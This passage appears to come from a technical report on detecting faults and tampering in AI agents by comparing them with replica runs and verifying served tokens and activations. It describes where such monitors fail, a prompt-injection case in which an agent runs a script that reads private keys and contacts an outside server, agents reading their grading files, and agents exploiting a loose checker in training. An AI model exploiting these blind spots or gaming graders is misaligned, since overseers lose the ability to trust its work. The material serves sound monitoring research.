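The two copies' inputs can differ slightly even when the operator intends them to be the same. If the prompt includes the current time, a replica that starts after midnight may treat an invoice as overdue when the deployed agent did not. A supplier's record may change between the two copies' lookups. If a lookup times out for only one copy, that copy may question a bill that the other approves.

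Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, name tool execution and timing as possible causes of variation between runs, but do not measure their effect separately from the model's. How much these causes contribute will depend on the agent's tools.

### Batch-invariant serving

Thinking Machines removed the effect of server load by keeping the order of additions for each request the same at every batch size, a property called batch invariance. The hardest step to fix was attention, in which the model combines information from all the earlier tokens. Ordinary software might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250, or into more or fewer parts, depending on how busy the chip is. The modified software always splits them into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

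With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but generating text took longer. A smaller model needed 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

By late 2026, anyone running an open model could use this kind of serving, but it was not the normal way to run one. Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, offer it as an option. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as a beta that users must switch on, and SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists it as off by default. According to vLLM's documentation, its version once required NVIDIA's H100 generation or newer but now also supports older NVIDIA chips and some from AMD and Intel. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built the technique into its training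 software for DeepSeek-V4.

Deterministic inference is slower, which has probably delayed its adoption. In September 2025, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported an average slowdown of 34%. Gond and colleagues found that making one of 11 simultaneous requests repeatable cut the server's total output from 931 to 415 tokens per second, because all 11 had to use the slower calculations. They suggested in January 2026 that this might be why operators mostly limited the technique to debugging and verification.

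Newer methods make output repeatable with less slowdown. Zhao and colleagues pad batches to a fixed size during generation, so they can keep most of the faster calculations. Xin and colleagues fix only the few software choices that depend on the batch. In their tests, published in November 2026, existing repeatable modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as ordinary serving, while their method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long.

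The existing modes also don't always produce identical results. Qin and colleagues tested two configurations each of vLLM and SGLang on two models. Three of the four configurations passed every test on Llama 3.1 8B, but all four produced mismatches in every kind of test on Gemma 3 4B. The tests required every bit of the model's token scores to match, so many of these mismatches would not have changed the chosen token.

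One test is especially relevant to open-loop comparison, where the deployed agent generates text one token at a time but the replica reads that text as a block. Software may use different calculations for generating and reading. On the Llama model, one SGLang configuration matched in only 3 of 384 such comparisons, though it passed all the tests that varied the batch.

Customers who rent a model get weaker assurances. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* says that setting a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, gets only a "best effort" at repeatable output. Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, which covers OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud, says some variation is still common even when the seed and the reported server configuration are the same. A user on OpenAI's forum notes in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that OpenAI had marked the setting for retirement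 in one interface and left it out of a newer one.

### How small differences grow in agents

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs of coding agents to see how much these effects matter over a long task. They tested three models, each with two sets of surrounding software and two temperature settings, and ran every combination ten times on each of 500 real programming problems.

Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. With DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, the median first difference came at token 5 at the usual temperature. Runs at temperature zero still diverged, but later, at a median of token 56.

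Some of these early differences changed the outcome. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the agent had to add a feature to the web framework Django. The runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first searched a single file and later inserted its change in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the problem.

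Across the combinations, the share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs. Results on individual problems varied much more than these totals. In one set-up, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so five identical agents would have had mixed results on 37.4% of problems.

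Mehta's study covers shorter tasks and compares actions instead of tokens. Four models answered 200 questions ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. The questions required combining facts from several documents, and the agents could search for documents, read one or give an answer. On average across the models, the runs had taken different actions by the second step on 18.8% of questions. The rate was 50.5% for Llama 3.1 70B but 4–6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

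These rates depend heavily on what counts as the same action. Mehta also reports that two Claude runs had matching actions through the second step only 74% of the time, averaged over half of the questions. That is too low if runs separated by then on only 4–6% of all the questions, so the two figures must use different definitions. An operator can't take a baseline from the study without first choosing its own definition.

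Early agreement barely predicted whether the final answer was right. When a question the model answered correctly was paired with one it answered wrongly, the correct one had higher agreement at step two 49% to 60% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. Measures based on all ten completed runs did better, at 62% to 78%. Alerting a clerk whenever two copies take different early steps would therefore mostly waste the clerk's time.

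Task length also matters. Mehta measured how much the number of steps varied between runs, as a percentage of the average. This variation rose from 8% on the questions to 18% on coding tasks for Claude, and from 22% to 69% for Llama, even though the coding tests used a lower temperature.

Mehta ran Llama 3.1 70B five times on each of 20 questions at temperature zero and got an average of 2.3 different action sequences per question. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran the same model on the same kind of questions on GPUs they controlled directly, and repeated runs at temperature zero were identical. Shared servers could explain the difference, though the two studies were not a controlled comparison.

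### What an operator can remove, record or only measure

The options depend on whether the company runs the model itself or rents it.

| Source of disagreement | Company runs its own model | Company rents a model |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Record the seed and replay it | Measure it, unless the provider guarantees a seed |
| Server load | Remove it with batch-invariant serving | Measure it |
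| Expert routing | Remove the rounding effects in the same way, and measure the effect of any limits on experts | Measure it |
| Hardware and software versions | Remove the difference by matching both | Measure it |
| Clocks and live data | Record the values and replay them | Record the values and replay them |
| Tool timing | Replay results and timeouts for matching calls, and measure the effect on new calls | Replay results and timeouts for matching calls, and measure the effect on new calls |

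If both copies use the same seed and the same arithmetic, any remaining disagreement is strong evidence of tampering or a serving fault. But the replica also repeats the deployed agent's unlucky draws, so it can't catch the agent's occasional errors. An operator looking for those errors should let the copies sample independently and accept more disagreement when nothing is wrong.

Setting the temperature to zero can also make the agent worse. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' set-ups, it cut the share of problems DeepSWE-preview solved from 31.4% to 20.4%, while another model, Devstral-2, was almost unaffected. Lowering the temperature only for the replica would preserve the deployed agent's performance, but the two copies would then follow different policies.

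### Measuring baseline disagreement

The invoice company can measure the remaining disagreement by running two copies that it has good reason to think are sound:

1. Start both copies from the same approved version, with the same instructions and memory, and have clerks check a sample of their decisions. If both copies already have a fault, the baseline will include its effects.
2. Give both copies the same live invoices, at busy and quiet times. One copy should do the real work and the other should run in the sandbox, because two sandboxed copies would not reveal disagreement caused by the stand-in tools.
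3. Compare them with the same method that the monitor will use.
4. Calculate a separate rate for each type of task.
5. Repeat the measurement after any change to the model, instructions, tools, serving software or hardware.

A single overall divergence rate can cause false alarms when the mix of work changes. Suppose a normal day brings 9,000 ordinary bills with a baseline divergence rate of 2%, and 500 credit notes and 500 foreign-currency bills with a baseline of 20% each. The company expects 180 + 100 + 100 = 380 divergences. If credit notes replace 500 of the ordinary bills at the end of the month, the expected count rises to 470. That is almost five standard deviations above normal, although both copies are working as before.

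Rare tasks need longer measurement. For a true rate $p$ and $n$ independent inputs, the measured rate will usually fall within this distance of $p$:

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With one day's 500 credit notes, the 20% disagreement rate could be estimated to within about 3.5 percentage points, and with ten days' notes, to within about 1.1. The uncertainty is larger than this if many of the notes come from one supplier and cause disagreement for the same reason.

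OpenAI's documentation says each response includes a "system fingerprint", a code that changes when OpenAI updates its server configuration. This may happen a few times a year, and a new code is a good reason to measure again. If a provider offers no such code, the company can run a second replica on a small share of its invoices. If both replicas start to disagree more with the deployed agent and also with each other, the likely cause is harder invoices or a change in the servers they share. If the replicas still agree with each other as often as before, the company should look for a change in the deployed agent or its real tools.

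## Choosing which parts of two runs to compare

The choice of what to compare affects how often two copies disagree when both are working correctly, and how likely the monitor is to detect a fault. Software engineers faced a simpler version of this choice when they began testing programs against each other.

### Differential testing

A test is useful only if someone can judge its result, and for complex software, working out the right answer can be harder than writing the test. In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) avoids this problem by running the same test on several comparable programs and investigating any difference in their results. McKeeman used the method on C compilers. The method takes a lot of computing but little human effort, because people look only at the few tests that produce a difference.

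Two C compilers can produce different results from the same program and both be correct, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler. When McKeeman's system found a difference, it reran the test with checks for operations that the standard doesn't define, and discarded the test if a check failed. The test programs also printed only a few digits of decimal numbers, so that rounding errors would not show up as differences.

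Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, prevented the problem with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs with only one correct result each. Csmith has to avoid 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined, and ensure that the result doesn't depend on any of 52 other choices left to the compiler. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a single number calculated from the final values of its main variables. Comparing checksums ignores how each program reached those values.

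In three years, Yang and colleagues found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. They never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, whereas Knight and Leveson's separately written programs often failed together. Yang and colleagues suspect the compilers didn't share errors because they represent programs internally in very different ways. If all the compilers had made the same mistake, the method would have missed it.

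The invoice company can't design its inputs the way Csmith does. An invoice usually has one correct decision, but an agent can reach and describe that decision in many acceptable ways. The company therefore has to decide which differences between runs to ignore.

One way to choose which parts to compare is to measure how often each part differs between identical copies. Twitter's *Diffy* (2015) describes a tool for testing new versions of online services. Diffy sends each request to one copy of the new version and two copies of the old one. Differences between the two old copies must be noise, such as timestamps or random choices. For each type of difference, Diffy counts how often the old copies disagree with each other and how often the new copy disagrees with one of them. If the two rates are about the same, it ignores that type of difference.

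The monitoring tool must count differences over many requests. Suppose each response contains a random yes or no. On a quarter of requests, the two old copies will match and the new one will differ by chance, so a tool that judged each request separately would keep reporting a fault that doesn't exist.

The invoice company could use Diffy's method with the deployed agent in place of the new version and two replicas in place of the old ones. Suppose the replicas word their messages to suppliers differently on 97% of invoices but pay different accounts on only 0.1%. If the deployed agent differs from a replica on 97% of messages and 1% of accounts, the company needs to investigate the accounts but not the wording. But if the deployed agent also makes a false promise in one message out of 200, the 97% will barely change. Exact comparison doesn't work for wording that varies this much, so the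 company needs another way to check the messages.

### Seven levels of comparison

The table shows what a monitor could compare in two runs on the same invoice.

| What the monitor compares | A difference it catches | A difference it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Answer text | One run promises payment on Friday and the other on Monday | Both runs report "Invoice processed", but one approved it and the other rejected it |
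| Final decision | One run approves and the other rejects | Both approve, but only one checked past payments |
| Set of tools | Only one run checks past payments | Both read the delivery record, but one approves the invoice before reading it |
| Order of tools | One run approves before reading the delivery record | Both make the same calls in the same order, but pay different accounts |
| Arguments (the details in each call) | One run pays account 4417 and the other pays 9020 | Both make the same payment call, but the bank rejects one of them |
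| Resulting state | Only one ledger shows a payment | Both ledgers match, but one run also copied the supplier register to an outside server |
| System calls and network traffic | Only one run contacts the outside server | Both contact the bank's server, but ask it to pay different amounts |

An even stricter method compares individual tokens between copies that use the same random seed. It works better for finding faults in how a provider serves the model than for judging what the agent did.

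Some levels of comparison include others. If two runs call the same tools in the same order, they must also have used the same set of tools. But the names of the tools don't determine the final decision, as Khatchadourian (2026) points out in *Replayable Financial Agents*. A monitor that compares only tool names or only final decisions can miss a difference in the other.

Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 recorded runs on invented financial cases. In one task, agents investigated faulty data records and decided whether to repair, escalate or quarantine each one. Claude Sonnet 4 handled each of 50 cases three times. All three runs reached the same decision on 84% of cases, but they used the same set of tools on 56% and used them in the same order on only 26%.

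Two runs would agree more often than three. If an agent makes one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, two runs agree 82% of the time, and three runs all agree 73% of the time. Even so, a monitor that compared the order in which the agent used its tools would have recorded far more disagreements than one that compared decisions.

Some of those extra disagreements could matter. In a case with a negative trade price, all three runs ended in quarantine, but only one called the tool that refers a case to a person. Comparing only the decisions would have missed this. The runs also may not have agreed on quarantine, because the software recorded "quarantine" whenever it couldn't find a decision in the model's answer. In a separate task on suspicious transactions, GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, called the same tools in the same order in all eight runs of three cases, but its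 decision changed. Khatchadourian did not measure whether any of these differences would have caused harm.

### Measuring how much two traces differ

Checking whether two traces are identical gives only a yes or no. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) uses two scores that range from 0 to 1.

Tool-sequence similarity compares the names of the tools in order. Let $s$ and $s'$ be the two lists of names, and let $d(s,s')$ be the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one list into the other. The score is

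$$\mathrm{TSS} = 1 - \frac{d(s,s')}{\max(|s|,|s'|)}$$

Argument consistency compares the details in each call. Let $f_i$ and $f'_i$ be the sets of labelled values in the two runs' calls at step $i$, and let $n$ be the number of steps that both runs reach. The score is the average share of values that the two calls have in common:

$$\mathrm{AC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|f_i \cap f'_i|}{|f_i \cup f'_i|}$$

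A step where the runs call different tools counts as 0. For more than two runs, Yagubyan averages over all the pairs.

Here is an invented pair of traces for one invoice:

| Step | Deployed agent | Replica |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read order (order: 310) | Read order (order: 310) |
| 2 | Read delivery record (order: 310) | Check past payments (supplier: Oak) |
| 3 | Approve (invoice: 88, account: 4417, note: "Chairs") | Approve (invoice: 88, account: 4417, note: "40 chairs") |

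Replacing one tool name out of three makes the lists match, so the tool-sequence similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The arguments match completely at step 1 and not at all at step 2. At step 3, the two calls share two of their four distinct values, which gives 0.5. The argument consistency is therefore (1 + 0 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.5.

The second score, argument consistency, weights every value equally. If the notes matched but the replica paid account 9020, it would still be 0.5. Extra steps can also change the score. If the replica checked past payments and then also read the delivery record, the tool-sequence similarity would rise to 0.75, but the argument consistency would fall to 0.33 because the deployed agent's approval would now be compared with the replica's delivery lookup. Yagubyan acknowledges this problem with how steps are aligned.

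Yagubyan ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and scheduling a meeting, which produced 1,140 traces. Tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency averaged 0.69. Fewer than 5% of final messages matched exactly, even when the runs had used the same tools in the same order. A monitor that required identical text would therefore report a disagreement on almost every run.

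Combinations of model and task with high tool-sequence similarity produced correct results 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for those with low similarity. This identifies the kinds of work on which an agent is unreliable, but it doesn't show that a run is probably wrong because it differs from another. Argument consistency had no clear relationship with correctness, and Yagubyan concludes that differences in arguments are harmless. Many are, such as searching for "alice" instead of "Alice", but others, such as a wrong account number, can cause harm, and an average over every argument is little evidence about the few that matter most.

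### Checking only the first two calls

Yagubyan recommends a lightweight monitor that compares only the first two tool calls with a reference trace, because 60% of first divergences occurred in those calls. But even the hard tasks took an average of only three calls, so the runs had few later chances to diverge. The figure might be much lower for an agent that makes 50 calls.

The tasks were also all ordinary requests, so the study doesn't show whether the check would catch misbehaviour, which can begin late. If an attacker hides a command in a delivery record that the agent opens with its second call, the command can't affect any call before the third, so a monitor that stops after two calls would miss the attack.

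In Khatchadourian's negative-price case, the run that called for a person made its second lookup in a different place from the other two, so this check would have flagged it. But the clerk would have seen only a change in the order of lookups, since the call to a person came fifth. Mehta's finding that early agreement barely predicts a correct answer is another reason to doubt the method. Checking two calls takes little compute and gives an estimate of how consistent an agent is, but a monitor meant to catch harmful actions has to cover the whole run.

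### Comparing what each run changed

Different sequences of calls can do the same job, and a correct sequence can still fail to have the intended effect. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) therefore judges agents by the changes they make. The benchmark has 224 tasks in copies of workplace software such as Slack and Google Calendar. It saves the contents of the database before and after each run, then lists every record the agent added, deleted or altered.

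The benchmark ignores fields that always vary, such as the time of the last update. Any other change the task didn't call for counts as a side effect, and the agent fails. If the benchmark checked only that the intended change happened, it would pass an agent that paid the right supplier but also deleted an old invoice.

*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) notes that other agent benchmarks also compare the final state because more than one path can be correct. The invoice company could do the same by comparing the changes made to the real ledger with the simulated changes that the replica's stand-in tools recorded.

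Checking the state directly is also more accurate than asking a language model to judge the run. In *OpenComputer* (2026), ordinary code that read the software's state matched human reviewers on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model that judged the agent's steps and screenshots matched them on 95. Both checked whether the agent had completed its task, which is easier to define than whether a difference between two runs matters.

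### When the output is correct but the run is not

An agent can produce the right output and still do something harmful along the way. In *SINGED*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary jobs, such as removing personal details from a document, and offered them three programs for each. All three produced the same correct output, but one also did something forbidden, such as sending data elsewhere or reading an unrelated file.

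In the first experiment, all 180 outputs were correct, but the agents ran the harmful program in 27 trials. All 27 came from the 60 trials that listed that program first. In a larger test with 20 models, agents ran it in 167 of 1,500 trials.

Xu and colleagues also prove that no method can find these cases from the output alone. When a safe run and a harmful one have the same request, input and output, no one who sees only those three things can tell the runs apart. If both kinds are equally common, no rule based on them can classify such runs correctly more than half the time.

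Comparing a replica's outputs with the original's has the same problem, and comparing their choice of program may not help much either. When the harmful program was at the top of the list, the model Kimi K2.5 ran it in 22 of 25 trials, so a second copy would usually have made the same choice.

A complete list of tool calls can still miss harmful actions, because when an agent runs a script, the trace shows the command that started it but not what the script does. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) therefore records system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. In the paper's example, an attacker adds an instruction telling the agent to run a script just before it reports its results. The trace shows one successful command, while the system calls show the script opening the user's private keys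 and connecting to an outside server.

AgentSpy also compares runs. It counts how often each run starts each program, opens each file and contacts each server, then converts the counts into shares. If item $i$ has share $x_i$ in one run and $y_i$ in the other, the similarity of the two runs is

$$\frac{\sum_i \min(x_i, y_i)}{\sum_i \max(x_i, y_i)}$$

AgentSpy calculates this separately for programs, files and servers, then averages the results. If one run contacts server A 10 times and server B twice, and another contacts A 20 times and B four times, their server similarity is 1 because each server receives the same share of contacts in both runs.

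Bühler and colleagues tested the score on 77 tasks with three models. In 92.2% of comparisons, groups of runs on the same task were more similar than groups that included runs on another task. The test was easy because they chose the other task to be as different as possible. The score can also hide rare events. If one run contacts the bank's server 100 times, and the other contacts it 99 times and an attacker's server once, their server similarity is 0.99/1.01, or 0.98. A monitor should therefore report any unfamiliar server, however high the score is.

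The recordings were more useful when people read them. Two of the researchers reviewed 88 combinations of model and task in which all three runs had passed every test of the result. In 16 of them (18%), at least one run included an action unrelated to the task, such as an unnecessary web search. In six, the agent had read the files used to grade it.

Bühler and colleagues used fixed rules to detect attacks instead of comparing runs. One rule forbids opening private keys. The rules caught 14 of 18 attacks that the agent carried out and raised no false alarms in 32 other runs. In all four missed attacks, a script added an attacker's address to a project's settings, inside the folder where the agent was allowed to work. A replica without the malicious script might have exposed that change.

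### Strict on actions, loose on wording

The best evidence on how strictly to compare runs comes from *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that checks runs against a reference solution. Agents can look things up as often as they like, but every action that changes something must match the reference. Identifiers must match exactly, while a language model judges whether text such as an email is close enough. On 450 runs that people had labelled, this method's verdicts matched their labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model judging alone. An operator can't expect the same accuracy from comparing replicas, because a replica can be wrong, whereas people wrote and checked the reference solutions.

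The results support comparing consequential actions strictly and wording loosely, though a loose comparison should still check meaning. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, score two actions as 0 if each implies the other, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. "You will be paid on Friday" and "Your payment will arrive on Friday" should therefore score 0, and changing one of the days to Monday should raise the score to 1. They designed the score to train agents to behave more consistently, and have not tested it as a monitor.

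A loose check is also easier to fool. *ARE* (2025), which describes the software behind Gaia2, reports that agents learned to exploit the checking method during training. The software's developers then added a test of whether the agent's messages made sense.

Consequential actions include more than changes to records. Bühler and colleagues point out that reading a private key changes nothing but can still be a serious violation. Failing to look something up can matter just as much, as when an agent approves a bill without checking past payments. The invoice company might therefore compare its runs like this:

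| Part of the run | How to compare it |
|---|---|
| Decision, amount and account number | Require an exact match |
| Other changes to records | Require an exact match, except for timestamps |
| Check of past payments | Require it in both runs |
| Files opened and servers contacted | Report anything sensitive or unfamiliar, even if both runs did it |
| Messages to suppliers | Compare the meaning |
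| Order of other lookups | Record it, but don't count it as a disagreement |

The company should keep a record of the order of lookups even though it doesn't count differences in order as disagreement, because a clerk may need the record to work out why two decisions differ.

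## Replaying the agent's tokens with the same random seed

The strictest way to compare two copies is token by token. A trusted copy of the model processes the deployed model's prompt and reply, using the same random seed to compute which token should have appeared at each position. If the reply differs from those tokens by more than rounding can explain, the server may have run a different model, used different settings or received a different prompt.

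An operator could apply this check to every model call in an agent's run, but the published tests used ordinary chat prompts and fairly small open models.

### Reading a reply instead of writing it again

The trusted copy checks the agent's tokens instead of writing its own reply. A model has to run 500 times in sequence to write 500 tokens, because each token depends on the ones before it, but it can check 500 existing tokens in a single run by calculating every position in parallel. Writing is slow mainly because the chip has to reload the model's data from memory for each new token (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025, *TOPLOC*). According to Karvonen and colleagues, a model can often read three to five times as many tokens per second as it can write.

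Reading the deployed model's tokens also keeps the trusted copy on the same path, so one mismatch doesn't cause others, as Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues explain in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). Suppose the deployed model writes "query" where the trusted copy predicted "approve". The trusted copy records one mismatch, keeps "query" in the text and computes the next token from there.

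The company can save more by checking only a random sample. If the invoice agent writes 500 tokens per invoice, 1% of a day's 10,000 invoices provides 50,000 tokens, which is plenty to find a fault that affects every request. But the sample could easily miss a rare fault. The routing error that at first affected 0.8% of requests to one of Anthropic's models would have affected, on average, fewer than one of those 100 invoices.

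### How Token-DiFR scores a token

Karvonen and colleagues call their method Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference". Its main version is for Gumbel-Max sampling, which vLLM and most other modern serving programs use to draw random tokens.

The model gives each possible token $i$ a score $\ell_i$, called a logit. The serving program then draws a random number $g_i$ for each token from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the high side. It multiplies that number by the temperature $T$ and adds it to the logit:

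$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

The token with the highest total wins. Over many draws, each token wins with the probability that the model assigns to it:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

All the randomness is in the numbers $g_i$, which the seed fixes. A trusted copy with the same seed and settings adds the same numbers to its own logits, so its token can differ from the agent's only if its logits differ.

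Let $\hat{t}$ be the token that the trusted copy expects and $t^*$ the token in the reply. The trusted copy calculates the gap between their totals:

$$\delta = z_{\hat{t}} - z_{t^*}$$

The table works through one position in an invoice decision, with invented numbers, three candidate tokens and a temperature of 1.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Random number | Total | Gap if the reply contains this token |
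|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve | 2.0 | 57% | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| query | 1.5 | 35% | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0 |
| reject | 0.0 | 8% | −0.3 | −0.3 | 2.7 |

The trusted copy's token is "query", which drew a high random number. If the reply contains "approve" instead, a test based on probabilities alone would not flag it, since "approve" is the most likely token. Checking with the seed shows a mismatch with a gap of 0.3. Rounding rarely causes a gap that large. In tests of Qwen3-8B on matching servers, only about one honest token in 1,000 had a gap above 0.21. But rounding could easily have swapped the two highest totals if they had been 2.400 and 2.399.

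Many services also exclude very unlikely tokens before they draw. If a reply contains a token that the trusted copy would have excluded, the gap is infinite. Token-DiFR therefore clips each gap at a maximum, $\Delta_{\max}$, and then averages over all $n$ tokens in a batch:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\min(\delta_j, \Delta_{\max})$$

Suppose the maximum is 2, and a batch of 100 tokens contains 98 matches, one gap of 0.3 and one of 2.7. The larger gap is capped at 2, so the average is (0.3 + 2) / 100, or 0.023. The operator compares this average with a threshold based on replies from servers known to be sound. A well-chosen maximum can cut the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

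### How many tokens a check needs

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models on 2,000 chat prompts. Over 98% of tokens typically matched on replay when the server was working correctly. They then introduced faults, such as 4-bit compression, which stores each of the model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16. A provider might do this to save money, though it lowers quality somewhat.

They report detection as AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a batch of tokens from a faulty server gets a higher score than a batch from a sound one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check.

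| Fault | Tokens that still match | AUC with 300 tokens | AUC with 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 85% | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 4-bit compression of the weights | 93% | 0.9993 | 1.0000 |
| 8-bit compression of stored results for earlier tokens | 96% | 0.9218 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 99% | 0.5561 | 0.7688 |

Even with the wrong seed, 85% of tokens match because only one token is likely to be sampled in most positions, so a check needs many tokens. In 300 tokens, the 4-bit model produces about 21 mismatches, while servers that are working correctly and running the same serving software produce between zero and about nine, depending on the hardware.

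An AUC of 0.9993 overstates how well a monitor would work in daily use. Most batches it checks come from sound servers, so it needs a threshold with very few false alarms. When Karvonen and colleagues counted only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%, the AUC for 4-bit compression at 300 tokens fell to 0.977. It reached 1.0000 with 1,000 tokens, the length of only a couple of the company's invoices.

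Simply counting mismatches would waste much of the evidence. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured honest mismatches on four models. Only 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens failed to match, but an alarm on any mismatch would have gone off for 41% to 87% of replies. The mismatches were concentrated where the two highest totals were nearly tied. Where these totals were closest, roughly 10% to 40% of tokens failed to match, compared with fewer than 0.1% where they were furthest apart.

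An average works well for detecting a fault that affects every reply slightly, but it can hide a fault that affects only a few tokens. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that, 1% of the time, ignored the logits and picked at random from the two most likely tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ordinary average did not reveal the bug, but an average of only the largest 0.01% of gaps revealed it with 10,000 tokens.

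The invoice company might care about a single token, such as an "approve" that an intruder's software had substituted for "query". On Qwen3-8B, the trusted copy's settings excluded about one honest token in 2,000. Raising an alarm for every extreme token would therefore be impractical, since 5 million tokens a day would produce 2,500 false alarms. Checking only the 10,000 tokens that state a decision would cut the number to about five at the same rate, but would miss an intruder who altered the reasoning that led to the decision.

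### When the hardware or software differs

For the two smaller models, changing the chips or the serving software barely affected detection. Qwen3-30B-A3B was much more sensitive to these changes. About 99.9% of its tokens matched when both copies used the same chips and software, compared with 97% when the deployed copy ran on an older chip and 95% when it ran on a different serving program.

That last set-up was honest, yet its average gap before clipping was 0.06, slightly more than the 0.05 for the 4-bit model. After Karvonen and colleagues added these runs to the honest baseline, Token-DiFR could still detect 4-bit compression, but 8-bit compression of the stored results became hard to detect. Even before that, they could not reliably detect the small temperature change in the table, because the table's baseline combined different chips. With identical chips and software, they could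 detect it from a few thousand tokens.

Someone therefore has to decide which differences are acceptable. If the operator accepts any serving program the provider uses, the test has to be less sensitive; otherwise, a different program can count as a fault.

The method also has to follow the provider's sampling procedure exactly. Many providers speed up their service with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a way to check tokens generated this way but have not tested it. The server would have to record how it arrived at each token.

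### Checking the model's internal activity

When a compressed model picks the same token as the original, the token provides no evidence of the compression. But the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally to produce each token, usually still differ slightly from the original's. Activation-DiFR, from the same paper, compares those numbers.

For each token it wants to make checkable, the server has a list $a$ of several thousand activations. It multiplies the list by a random matrix $P$, which reduces it to a short list of perhaps eight or 32 numbers, and sends these with the reply. The trusted copy does the same with its own activations $\hat{a}$ and measures the distance between the two short lists:

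$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat{a} \rVert$$

Multiplying by a random matrix roughly preserves distances, so the distance between two short lists is close to the distance between the full ones. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression with an AUC of 0.9997, and the two copies did not need the same sampling seed.

TOPLOC, the older method by Ong and colleagues, keeps only the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer. Rounding affects small activations most, so the largest ones stay nearly the same across different chips. The server records them once every 32 tokens and encodes them as the coefficients of a polynomial. Each record takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for all of a small Llama model's last-layer activations over the same 32 tokens. In their own tests, Ong and colleagues detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and had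 no false alarms.

Later teams got worse results from TOPLOC. Karvonen and colleagues report that its single threshold for all models fails to detect small changes such as compression. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports a detection rate of 82.59% for TOPLOC, compared with 96.02% for the paper's own method. Both assessments come from competitors. Even when Karvonen and colleagues trained a separate detector on TOPLOC's measurements, Activation-DiFR needed less data for the same accuracy. With an older chip on the server and a newer one for the trusted copy, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token to detect 8-bit compression with an AUC of 0.999, while TOPLOC needed 32.

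Neither activation method can check how the server chose its tokens. A server could output any text, run the correct model over it and send activations that match perfectly. A provider trying to cut costs would save nothing this way, because it would still have to run the full model, but that would not deter an intruder who wanted to change the invoice agent's decisions. Token-DiFR could reveal such changes if the operator looked at large individual gaps as well as the average.

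### Checks for customers without the weights or seed

Token-DiFR requires the model's weights, the full text of the prompt and reply, and the random seed. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that customers of a closed model never have all of these. The provider can check its own servers, and a customer can check a company that serves an open model. Cryptographic proofs could keep the weights secret, but the same paper reports that the most efficient earlier system took about 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a model takes to read the text.

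At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so no seed is needed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used temperature-zero sampling to test five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's replies were close to those of the uncompressed model, and Silicon Flow's resembled the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three diverged more. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference, so greater divergence didn't necessarily mean a worse model. A dishonest provider could also pass the test by serving the full model only at temperature zero.

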